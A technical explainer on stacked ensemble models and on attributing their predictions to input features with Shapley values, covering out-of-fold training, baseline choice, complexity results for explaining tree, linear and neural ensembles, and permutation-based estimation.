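# Explaining stacked ensembles: tracing a prediction through opaque models back to the input features

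## What a stacked ensemble is and what it means to explain its prediction

A stacked ensemble, or stack, is a machine-learning model that combines several models by means of a further one. The first-level models each make a prediction from the same input, and one more model, trained on those predictions, turns them into the final answer. A lender might train a neural network and two kinds of decision-tree model to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, then train a small fourth model that takes the three estimates and returns the figure on which the lender acts. The first-level models are the base learners and the model above them is the meta-learner. As a function, the stack is

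$$F(x) = g(f_1(x), \ldots, f_K(x)),$$

where $x$ is the list of input features for one case (income, age, missed payments), $f_1$ to $f_K$ are the base learners, and $g$ is the meta-learner. The symbol $z_k = f_k(x)$ stands for the output of base learner $k$.

Stacks often predict well, but they are hard to interpret. Many base learners are already opaque, because nobody can follow by inspection how their thousands of parameters turn an input into an output. In the basic design, the meta-learner takes only the outputs of these models, not the original features. Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025), in *XStacking*, call this a "nested black-box structure" and note that it complicates feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction. This matters in lending, for example, because a refused applicant can act on an explanation that cites missed payments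 but not on one that cites the output of the second base learner.

### Building a stack step by step

Suppose the training data are a table of $N$ rows, each with features $x_i$ and a known outcome $y_i$. Building the stack takes four steps.

1. Split the rows into $V$ parts of roughly equal size, called folds.
2. For each base learner and each fold, fit the learner on all the other folds and use it to predict the rows of the fold left out. At the end every row has, from each base learner, a prediction by a version that did not have that row in its training data. These are the out-of-fold predictions.
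3. Put the out-of-fold predictions in a new table with $N$ rows and $K$ columns, attach the known outcomes, and fit the meta-learner to predict the outcome from the columns.
4. Make the base learners ready for new data. Either refit each one on all $N$ rows, or keep its $V$ fold versions and average their outputs.

With 1,000 rows, five folds and three base learners, step 2 requires fifteen fits on 800 rows each. The meta-learner then trains on a table of 1,000 rows and three columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is $z_{ik} = f_k^{(-v(i))}(x_i)$, where $v(i)$ is the fold that contains row $i$ and the superscript means that base learner $k$ was fitted without that fold.

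Practice differs on step 4. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992), which introduced the method, retrained the base learners on the full data. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) does the same with four base models that estimate how long a jet engine can still run. AutoGluon's *How It Works*, the guide to an open-source tool that automatically builds models for tabular data, describes the averaging approach. In both designs, the base learners in use differ from the single fold version that filled a given row of the meta-learner's training table. An explanation of a training row based on its stored out-of-fold predictions therefore describes a slightly different model from the one in service.

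The meta-learner needs out-of-fold predictions because a model's predictions for its own training rows are too good. Suppose a base learner were only a look-up table of training rows and their outcomes. Its in-sample predictions would be perfect, so a meta-learner fitted on them would put all its weight on that learner, and the stack would fail on every new row missing from the table. Real learners memorise only in part, but some memorise more than others, and in-sample predictions favour those that memorise most. According to *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020), training on in-sample predictions can make overfitting grow from one level to the next, and the meta-learner's inputs in use then follow a different distribution from those in training.

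Out-of-fold predictions do not prevent leakage entirely. Some learners use the held-out fold to decide when to stop training, which leaks a little information, and Erickson and colleagues warn that each further layer can amplify this leakage. To counter this, they repeat the split several times and average the results. AutoGluon 1.0 added dynamic stacking to address the same problem.

AutoGluon's developers logged a run on 28 November 2026 that gives an idea of the size of the effect. It used 1,000 rows of census data with 14 features to predict which people have high incomes. The weighted combination of first-layer models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.814 in validation and 0.770 on test data. The deeper stack scored higher in validation (0.820) but lower on the test data (0.757). Leakage would produce that pattern, but so would picking the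 best of many models on so few rows, and a different second-layer model had the best test score of all. One small demonstration run cannot separate these causes.

### How stacking differs from other ensembles

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994) introduced bagging, which fits the same kind of model many times on random resamples of the training data and then averages the outputs or takes a vote. Boosting adds models in sequence, fitting each one to reduce the errors that the sum of its predecessors still makes; XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are well-known boosting programs. Plain averaging gives each of $K$ models the fixed weight $1/K$. All three methods specify the rule for combining the models, whereas stacking fits a model to learn that rule.

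Stacking overlaps with other ensemble methods and with model selection. Wolpert showed that plain averaging is a stack whose meta-learner ignores its training data, and that choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error is a stack whose meta-learner can only copy one of its inputs. He called both meta-learners extraordinarily dumb and expected better ones to improve results. Base learners may also be ensembles. AutoGluon bags each of its models before stacking them, and a boosted-tree model with hundreds of trees counts as one base learner.

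The form of $g$ matters most for later attribution. The simplest is a weighted sum, $g(z) = \sum_k w_k z_k$. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice is logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The meta-learner can also be as complex as any base learner. The jet-engine stack, for example, uses XGBoost. In classification, each base learner can output either just its predicted class or a confidence for every class. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, got the best results when the meta-learner received the confidences.

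A stacked ensemble can be more complex than $g(f_1(x), \ldots, f_K(x))$ in two ways. It can have more levels, with the outputs of several second-level models feeding a third level, and so on. The meta-learner can also take the original features alongside the predictions, so that $F(x) = g(f_1(x), \ldots, f_K(x), x)$. Wolpert's definition already allowed both. Erickson and colleagues combine them, using the same types of model in every layer, passing the raw features up each time, and taking a weighted average at the top.

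The number of fitted models grows quickly. AutoGluon's guide gives it as $M \times N \times K + 1$, where, in the guide's notation, $M$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of models per layer and $K$ the number of folds. Two layers of eleven models with eight folds would make 177. The logged census run had this layout but fitted its four forest-type models only once per layer, so the total was 120 plus the weighted combinations.

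### Where stacking came from and where it is in use

Wolpert's 1992 scheme left out one row at a time instead of a whole fold, and he acknowledged that choosing the base learners, meta-learner and meta-level inputs was largely "black art". In 1996 Breiman used a linear combination of predictors, with non-negative weights fitted by least squares to cross-validated predictions.

The theory came later, when *Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) proved a result for meta-learners from a parametric family, such as weighted sums. If outcomes and predictions are bounded, then as the data grow, the stack's error approaches that of the best member of the family, the one an oracle who knew the true distribution would pick. The exception is when the stack already learns at nearly the fastest rate statistically possible. The guarantee covers only accuracy, and it means that the stack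 in the long run predicts at least as well as each base learner, since a weighted sum can put all its weight on one of them.

Stacking is used today mainly in automated machine learning for tables, where software chooses, trains and combines models without expert help. Amazon's SageMaker cloud service offers multi-layer stacking as a built-in algorithm, according to AWS's *AutoGluon-Tabular* page. AutoGluon's default preset, meant for quick prototypes, does not use stacking. *PSEO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tunes the design of a multi-layer stack for each data set, and the tuned stacks had the best average rank, 2.96, among 16 methods on 80 data sets. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) applies the out-of-fold table to pre-trained models for image segmentation and object detection as well as classification.

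Simpler combinations also remain hard to beat. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of models for tables, found that peak accuracy required ensembling after training, in this case by taking a weighted average over different settings of a single type of model. Without it, the top three models on the leaderboard would all have ranked below the fourth. Stacked ensembles now also compete with tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained and need little fitting on a new table. In the benchmark results published with AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* (2026), the tool's strongest configuration is rated 1821, and TabFM, a single foundation model with default settings, is rated 1791.

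### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution explains a single prediction. It compares the explained instance $x$ with a reference input, the baseline $b$, and gives each feature $j$ a signed number $\phi_j$ for how much that feature moved the output away from the baseline output. If a loan applicant's predicted default risk is 30% and the baseline output is 10%, the attributions add up to the 20-point difference.

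The division is obvious only when the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. As soon as features interact, the effect of changing one depends on which others have already changed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work among players, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the changes could happen. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features,

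$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_\pi^j \cup \{j\}) - v(S_\pi^j) \right],$$

where the sum runs over all $d!$ orders $\pi$ of the features and $S_\pi^j$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in that order.

A model cannot run with a feature missing, so we must define the value function $v$ before we can use the formula. The simplest definition sets absent features to their baseline values, so $v(S)$ is the output for an input that takes its values from $x$ for features in $S$ and from $b$ for the rest.

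The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the explained instance be $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$.

| Order of switching | Change when $x_1$ switches | Change when $x_2$ switches |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 0$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 1$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
| Average | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |

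Either feature alone achieves nothing, and whichever comes second appears to do all the work. The average gives each of them half.

Three properties of the Shapley value matter for stacks, and all follow from the formula. The first, efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(b)$. Within any one order, each step starts where the last one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel and the changes add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. Averaging over orders does not change this total. In the example, $1/2 + 1/2 = f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$.

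Linearity means that if $f = a f_1 + c f_2$ with fixed numbers $a$ and $c$, then $\phi_j(f) = a\,\phi_j(f_1) + c\,\phi_j(f_2)$, as long as the instance and the baseline are the same throughout. This holds because the output of $f$ for any spliced input is the same weighted sum of the two models' outputs, and the formula only subtracts and averages such outputs. The null-feature property means that a feature the model does not use gets zero, because switching it never changes the output.

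Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, note that the Shapley value is provably the only rule that satisfies its full set of axioms. That uniqueness holds for a given value function. Change $v$ and the numbers change, with every axiom still in force. (Exact computation also requires the output for up to $2^d$ combinations of features, a serious cost when each one means running a whole stack.)

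### What the baseline does

If the baseline in the product example moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the second feature has the same value in the instance and the baseline. Switching it changes nothing, so $x_1$ gets the whole difference of 1. Both attributions are valid, but the first explains why the output is 1 for this case and 0 for a case with neither feature, while the second explains why it is 1 for this case and 0 for a case with only $x_2$.

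With real data, changing the baseline can change the attribution a lot. Chen and colleagues explained a neural network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. Against a baseline drawn from the general population, age and gender dominated the attribution. Against a baseline of older men, gender no longer contributed, age counted for less, and physical activity counted for much more. A doctor advising this patient would probably find the comparison with older men more useful, but the mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to use.

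Both of those baselines were sets of people. The sound way to use a set is to compute the attribution against each member and average the results. Averaging the members into one baseline first can give a different attribution. For example, suppose the model is the product $x_1 x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$, and the baselines are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The separate attributions for $x_1$ are $1/2$ and $0$, which average to $1/4$, but the attribution against the averaged baseline $(1/2, 1/2)$ is $3/8$. The two procedures agree for linear models, but many stacks are not linear.

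### Absent features that are correlated with present ones

The interventional value function fills in absent features from a set of baselines, regardless of the values of the present features. The observational value function fills them in with values that are likely given the present ones, so $v(S)$ is the average output over cases that share the instance's values on $S$. The two functions are equal when features are independent and can differ when they are not. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let them agree 90% of the time, and let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. At the instance $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. The interventional attributions are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Under the observational function, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the attributions are $\frac{1}{2}(0.5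 + 0.1) = 0.3$ for $x_1$ and $\frac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0) = 0.2$ for $x_2$. Both pairs sum to 0.5, but the observational function attributes two fifths of that total to a feature the model does not use.

Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version, both for that reason and because the conditional averages are much harder to estimate. Researchers have proposed many estimators and agree on none. However, the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that hardly occur in the data, where the model's output may be close to arbitrary. In the example, it pairs $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$ half the time, whereas real cases do so one time in ten. The observational version suits someone who wants to know what information a feature carries about the output. The interventional version is better for tracing what a stack computes, since it gives unused features an attribution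 of zero. Checking whether a given set of attributions reflects the computation requires separate tests.

### Which base learner mattered, and which feature

We can explain a stack's prediction by attributing the meta-learner $g$'s output to the base learners' outputs $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, or by attributing the whole stack $F$'s output to the original features. Both attributions sum to $F(x) - F(b)$, provided the baseline for $g$ is the base learners' outputs at $b$.

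The importance of the base learners can still differ from the importance of the features they use. Let $f_1(x) = x_1$, let $f_2(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and let the meta-learner take the plain average. Going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the stack's output from 0 to 1.5. Base learner 1 accounts for 0.5 of this increase and base learner 2 for 1. Yet $F(x) = x_1 + x_2/2$, so the feature $x_1$ accounts for 1 and $x_2$ for 0.5. Although the more important base learner is the only one that uses $x_2$, $x_1$ is the more important feature because it affects the output through both base learners.

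Stacking software reports the weights given to the models, but these weights don't explain a prediction in terms of the input features. In the logged census run, the final weighted combination put a weight of 1.0 on a single second-layer LightGBM model. That describes the top layer exactly, but the model's inputs are the 14 original features and the outputs of first-layer models, dozens of fitted models in all. The weight doesn't show whether age or working hours moved the prediction for a particular person.

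Chen and colleagues simulated a fraud-score model and a credit-score model, then fed both scores, along with other features held by a bank, into a third model that predicts whether a customer is a good risk. An attribution for the bank's model alone ranked the two scores as extremely important, which is little help to an applicant who cannot see how either score was calculated. When the researchers traced the attributions back to the original features, they found that the fraud score relied heavily on the number of months since the applicant's oldest credit account opened, and the credit score on the number of months since the last delinquency. The bank's own features had entered its model directly, so their attributions were already in terms an applicant could recognise. In a stack that passes raw features upward, a single feature can affect the meta-learner both directly and through the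 base learners, and an attribution for the meta-learner alone would count only the direct effect.

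## Whether stacking makes a model harder to explain than its parts

The usual argument that stacking compounds opacity is that the meta-learner takes only the base learners' outputs, and nobody understands how the base learners arrive at them. Explaining the meta-learner therefore accounts for a prediction only in terms of $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, and each of these outputs needs its own explanation. Garouani and colleagues call this a "nested black-box structure". The ensemble has $K + 1$ unexplained models instead of one.

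The premises do not hold for every stack. A modeller can stack shallow decision trees, which people do understand, and in some stacks the meta-learner takes the original features as well as the base models' outputs. Even when the premises hold, they imply only that an explanation of $g$ alone is incomplete, not that $F$ is hard to explain in terms of the original features. $F$ is still a function of $x$, so the Shapley value applies to it as to any other function. Whether stacking makes a model harder to explain than its parts depends on what opacity means.

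### Secrecy, complexity and cost

*How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity due to secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine learning. Technical illiteracy depends on the audience, so stacking has little effect on it. Theoretical computer scientists study another obstacle, which is that an explanation can take too long to compute, even for an expert who has the whole model. A stack may therefore be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex for a person to follow, or because an explanation would take too long to compute.

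When different firms own the base learners, each can keep its own model secret, so a full explanation requires all of them to cooperate. Stacking adds no secrecy when one organisation owns every part.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats transparency as the opposite of opacity and looks for it in the whole model, in its components and in the training algorithm. For the whole model, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that a person be able to inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A stack fails this test if any base learner that affects the result fails, since nobody can calculate $F(x)$ without that learner's output. Large boosted-tree models and neural networks already fail on their own, so stacking them doesn't reduce transparency. Stacking can reduce it when the parts are small enough to pass. A stack of three trees, each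 of depth three, requires at most nine yes-or-no questions and a weighted sum, which is feasible by hand. Thirty such trees require up to ninety questions. The work grows in proportion to the number of parts, so in this sense opacity adds up rather than compounds.

The argument that stacking compounds opacity is stronger when applied to a model's components. A model is decomposable if a person can explain each part of it separately, and according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, this requires every input to be readily interpretable. A logistic regression on income, age and missed payments meets this requirement. The same regression on the outputs of three opaque base learners has just as few coefficients but doesn't meet it, because nobody can explain why its inputs have the values they do.

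### Why the meta-learner's weights are a poor guide

Even the weights in $g(z) = \sum_k w_k z_k$ don't reliably show which base learners matter. All the base learners predict the same outcome, usually from the same features, so the outputs of good ones tend to be strongly correlated. Garouani and colleagues point out that correlated outputs give the meta-learner little information. The correlation also makes the individual weights close to arbitrary.

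In the extreme case, $z_1 = z_2$ on every row. Then only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ affects the predictions, and the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(3, -2)$ all describe the same model. With a correlation $\rho$ just below 1, least squares does pick out a single pair of weights, but imprecisely. For two outputs scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with $N$ training rows and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the standard formulas are

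$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N(1-\rho^2)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat w_1 + \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{N(1+\rho)}.$$

When the correlation between two base learners' outputs is $\rho = 0.99$, the variance of each weight is about 50 times what it would be if the outputs were uncorrelated, while the variance of the weights' sum is about half what it would be. Refitting on a new sample of training rows could therefore move much of the weight from one base learner to the other and hardly change the predictions.

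Constraints on the weights determine their values but don't make them more informative. When two learners are nearly identical, a penalty on squared weights tends to split the total evenly between them, whereas a ban on negative weights often gives it all to one. The split then reflects the fitting method more than the learners.

The sign of a base learner's weight can also mislead. Suppose two base learners share a source of error $e$, with $z_1 = y + e$ and $z_2 = y + 2e$. The combination $2z_1 - z_2$ equals $y$ exactly, so the best weights are 2 and −1. If $e$ is small, learner 2 is accurate, but its weight is negative because it serves only to cancel learner 1's error.

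Retraining can also shift attribution between the original features. Suppose one base learner relies on age and another on years in employment, and the two features rise together in the data. If retraining moves weight from the first learner to the second, predictions for typical applicants stay about the same, but attribution shifts from age to employment. Each attribution can be correct for the stack it describes, but neither supports the claim that the data made age more important than employment.

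### Five questions about a prediction

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how much computation it takes to explain a prediction. They call a class of models interpretable if an efficient algorithm can explain its predictions, and uninterpretable if none can. They considered classifiers with yes-or-no features and outputs, and ensembles that decide by a majority or weighted vote. The base models were decision trees, linear classifiers (a weighted sum of the features with a threshold) and neural networks. For each kind, they worked out how hard it is to answer five queries about a single prediction. For a refused loan applicant, the queries would be:

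- Checking a sufficient reason: does fixing a given set of features at the applicant's values guarantee a refusal, whatever the other features are?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there such a set with at most $d$ features?
- Minimum change: can changing at most $d$ features reverse the decision?
- Counting completions: if a given set of features stays fixed and the others take every possible combination of values, in what share of cases does the refusal stand?
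- Shapley value: what is the Shapley value of a given feature, assuming that the features are independent?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems among those whose "yes" answers are quick to verify, and coNP-complete problems are the counterpart for "no" answers. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level above NP. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

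| Query | One tree | Many trees | One linear classifier | Many linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
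| Shapley value | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

For trees, every query is harder on an ensemble than on a single model. For linear classifiers, counting completions and computing the Shapley value are already hard with one model. But Bassan and colleagues found that when the weights are whole numbers of modest size, these two tasks become easy for one linear classifier and stay #P-hard for a large ensemble of them.

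### Small parts, and few of them

Shrinking the base models does not make the ensemble easier to explain. The proof starts from a logical formula made of $n$ clauses joined by "or", such as "(A and not B) or (B and C)". For each clause, it builds a tiny classifier that outputs yes exactly when the clause holds. It then adds $n - 1$ classifiers that always output yes. A majority of the $2n - 1$ members is $n$ votes, so the ensemble needs only one satisfied clause to output yes, and it therefore computes the formula.

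The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for a yes exactly when the formula is true for every input. Checking this is coNP-complete, even when each clause mentions only three features. Each of these classifiers is easy to understand on its own, so the difficulty must come from combining them.

Using fewer base models does not help either if they are linear. Bassan and colleagues proved this with the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any of a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly a target $T$. Each feature represents whether one of the numbers is included. One linear classifier outputs yes if the total is below $T$, and another outputs yes if it is above $T$. If the ensemble outputs yes whenever at least one classifier does, it outputs no only when the total is exactly $T$. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 14, no selection adds up to the target, so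 the output is always yes. With a target of 16, choosing 3 and 13 changes the output to no. A method that could always determine quickly whether the output can change would therefore also solve subset sum quickly, and subset sum is NP-complete. The minimum-change query is also NP-complete with just two linear classifiers, and with five the complexity of finding a minimum sufficient reason rises to $\Sigma_2^P$.

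Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a method that is fast for every pair of linear classifiers, but many pairs are still easy to explain. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small numbers, a simple algorithm can solve it quickly by listing every total it can reach, and the same method works for two linear classifiers with coarsely rounded weights. The number of features also has to be large. Twelve yes-or-no features give only 4,096 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

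Each leaf of a decision tree covers the inputs that meet the conditions on the path to it, and the tree's output is constant across those inputs. To analyse a vote of $k$ trees, an algorithm can take one leaf from each, discard the combinations whose conditions contradict each other, and record the vote for the rest. With $m$ leaves per tree, there are at most $m^k$ combinations. For three trees of 32 leaves, that limit is 32,768, which a computer can easily handle, but for 500 such trees it exceeds $10^{750}$.

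For any fixed number of trees, this makes four of the five queries solvable in polynomial time. The fifth, the minimum sufficient reason, is NP-hard even for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if explanations matter. Modellers who stack can seldom use this advice, since one boosted-tree base learner often contains hundreds of trees.

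### From votes to meta-learners

These theorems all concern voting. Bassan and colleagues extend the hardness results to stacks in a brief remark. They note that if the meta-learner can act as a majority vote, as linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks all can, every hard case for voting is also a hard case for stacking. So even a stack with a small fixed number of linear base learners is hard to explain in the worst case. The more favorable result for small numbers of trees does not automatically carry over to stacks, because it depends on the type of meta-learner.

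The remark needs correcting for decision-tree meta-learners when there are many base learners. A tree tests one vote at a time, so it needs at least 300 million leaves to recognise a majority among 31 votes. But it needs only 32 leaves to output yes if any of the 31 base learners does. If the base learners are the clause classifiers described above, this rule reproduces the logical formula without any extra members, so the hardness result still holds.

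A meta-learner that can act as a vote might not do so once fitted. If it puts all its weight on one base learner, the stack is exactly as easy to explain as that learner. This literature proves theorems about classes of models but reports no experiments on real stacks, so it doesn't measure how often fitted stacks resemble the worst cases.

### The comparison with a large neural network

A sceptic can reply that this is not unique to stacks. The last layer of a neural network also takes its inputs from units that nobody can interpret, and nobody proposes to explain the network by listing that layer's weights. Researchers attribute the output to the input features and treat the layers as internal detail. On this view, a stack is one more function of $x$, and counting $K + 1$ models is only a way to divide one large computation into parts.

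Bassan and colleagues' result for neural networks supports the sceptic. A single network can reproduce an ensemble of networks. The member networks sit side by side with no connections between them, extra layers that pass values on unchanged bring the shallower ones to the same depth, and a final layer takes the weighted vote. Building this network takes polynomial time, and it is not much larger than its parts together, so no query falls in a strictly harder class for ensembles of networks than for single networks. There is no gap because all five queries are already intractable for a single network.

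A stack of neural networks is hard to explain because the networks themselves are, not because they are stacked. Stacking does make trees and linear models harder to explain, because combining them moves most explanation queries into a harder complexity class. Stacks that mix trees and neural networks also pose a practical problem. Fast exact methods for trees don't work on neural networks, and gradient-based methods get nothing useful from a tree because its output is flat almost everywhere, so neither kind of method can be applied to the whole stack.

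On the other hand, a stack can be easier to explain than a neural network, because each base learner estimates the outcome in the outcome's own units, whereas a hidden unit has no assigned meaning. A loan officer who sees three estimates of default risk at 5%, 6% and 31% learns that the models disagree about this applicant, and an analyst can check each model's record separately. They know which model to examine, but not why its estimate is so high.

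### Why sums are easy and votes are hard

The hardness results seem to contradict everyday practice. Data scientists routinely use the TreeSHAP algorithm to compute exact Shapley values for boosted models with hundreds of trees. Its running time is $O(TLD^2 + n)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $n$ features, according to *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021). For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and depth 5, that is roughly 400,000 steps. The running time grows linearly with the number of trees, whereas in the analysis of votes the number of trees was an exponent.

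TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs. Because Shapley values are linear, an algorithm can explain each tree separately and add the results. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) notes that every such algorithm for tree ensembles worked this way at the time.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for independent features, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing its average output. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output (the efficiency property), so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average output. Conversely, computing the average output under several altered feature distributions gives a system of linear equations that can be solved to recover the Shapley values.

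The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but the average result of a vote generally can't be calculated from the voters' averages alone. Suppose two base learners each output yes on half of all inputs, and the ensemble outputs yes if either does. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the ensemble's average output is 0.5 if the learners always agree, 0.75 if they are independent and 1 if they always disagree. Calculating it therefore requires knowing how the learners behave jointly, and the number of possible combinations of their outputs grows exponentially with the number of learners.

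*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the interventional value function or a single baseline, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for tree ensembles that sum their trees but is NP-hard for those that vote. The hardness proof for the single baseline represents each clause of a logical formula as a tree. The explained instance is all ones and the baseline all zeros, so mixing their features produces every possible combination of values. Each tree outputs yes if its clause holds and one extra feature is on. The proof then adds enough trees that always output no to make the vote require every clause. The extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some combination satisfies all the clauses, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

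The threshold makes Shapley values harder to compute even when the features don't interact. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied models that add up one separate function per feature. When features have few possible values, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for the sum but becomes #P-hard once a threshold turns the sum into a class. A feature then matters only in combinations where the others bring the total close enough to the threshold for that feature to change the result, and the algorithm has to count those combinations. Less precise coefficients make the counting easier. Of the explanation types they examined, only Shapley values became harder to compute when the model predicted a class instead of a number.

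The term "soft voting" is used for both sides of this distinction. Marzouk and colleagues use it for tree ensembles that add up their outputs, and find them easy to explain. In their work on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues use it for averaging probabilities and then applying a threshold, which is as hard to explain as weighted voting. How hard the attribution is to compute depends on whether it is for the average or for the resulting class.

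*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) gives an efficient exact algorithm for computing the Shapley values of the classifiers when the most popular label wins. Once the votes are known, classifiers that chose the same label are interchangeable, so the algorithm can count coalitions by size by multiplying polynomials. Credit for the classifiers can therefore be computed efficiently even when credit for the input features is intractable, because only the latter requires explaining how the input led to each vote.

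Some models are hard to explain even without stacking. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, with the observational value function and the training data as the distribution, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for models that output one of their features. They also found that it is #P-hard to compute them for the predicted probability of a single logistic regression, even when the features are independent and equally likely to be on or off. The logistic curve is smoother than a threshold, but it also makes the output nonlinear in the features.

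In a stack with a logistic meta-learner, the output before the logistic curve is applied is a weighted sum of the base learners' outputs, so its attributions are as easy to compute as theirs. Computing attributions for the final probability is #P-hard in the worst case, because a stack of one-question trees can reproduce any logistic regression on yes-or-no features. Boosted classifiers usually apply a logistic curve to their own sum of trees. If they pass the resulting probabilities to the meta-learner instead of the raw sums, the weighted sum already includes that nonlinearity, and its attributions are no longer easy to compute.

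## Explaining the whole stack as a single function

An end-to-end attribution treats the whole stack $F$ as one function of the original features. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for many stacks, but sampling methods can estimate them using only the stack's output for each input they try. Chen and colleagues point out that methods that work for any model can explain a series of models by treating it as one function, but that their estimates vary from run to run and take a lot of computation.

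### One function from raw features to output

The modeller writes a function that takes rows of raw features, applies the stored preprocessing steps, runs every base learner, passes the results to the meta-learner and returns the final number. The explanation method calls this function on altered inputs and compares the outputs.

Where the function begins determines which features receive attributions. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, wrapped the base learners and meta-learner of a credit-default stack in one function, but computed attributions for encoded data, in which 11 predictors had become 17 columns. Home ownership took up three of them. If the baseline person owns a home and the applicant rents, going from baseline to applicant by changing the "rent" column first creates someone who both rents and owns, while changing the "own" column first leaves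 only zeros, which is the code for another category. With the encoding inside the function, home ownership is a single feature that changes in one step, and the applicant gets 11 attributions instead of 17.

If the meta-learner is a logistic regression, the function can return either the probability or the log-odds, which are the weighted sum before the logistic curve is applied. The log-odds usually involve fewer interactions between features, so sampling estimates their feature attributions more accurately, but most readers find probabilities easier to understand.

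### The permutation estimator

The estimator compares the explained instance $x$ with a set of background rows, usually drawn from the training data. It uses the interventional value function, so $v(S)$ is the stack's average output over the background rows after the features in $S$ are set to their values in $x$.

1. Put the features in a random order and start from the unchanged background rows, whose average output is $v(\emptyset)$.
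2. Following the order, replace one feature at a time with the instance's value in every row. Credit each feature with the resulting change in the average output.
3. Do the same in the reverse order, starting again from the background rows.
4. Average the credits from the two directions, then average over several random orders.

Efficiency holds for each order separately, so the attributions add up to the correct total even after a single pass. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual attributions are accurate.

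Sampling error enters because the method tries only a few of the $d!$ possible orders. With two features, a single forward-and-backward pass covers both orders. It is also exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. The documentation of SHAP, a widely used explanation library, states this result, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved it in *Shapley Values*.

One pass in both directions can give wrong attributions when three features interact. For example, suppose the function is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with an instance of ones and a baseline of zeros. Only the last switch in each direction changes the output, so the pass credits the first and last features with $1/2$ each and the middle one with 0, when each should get $1/3$. Over random orders, each feature's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24, which falls to about 0.07 after ten passes. Error shrinks with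 the square root of the number of passes, so halving it takes four times as many.

The error stays within groups of interacting features. Mayer and Wüthrich tested a function of five features in which the first two interacted only with each other. One pass gave exact values for the first two. For the other three, it gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 instead of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, although their total was correct. A nonlinear meta-learner can make features interact even when they affect different base learners, so the error can spread across the whole stack.

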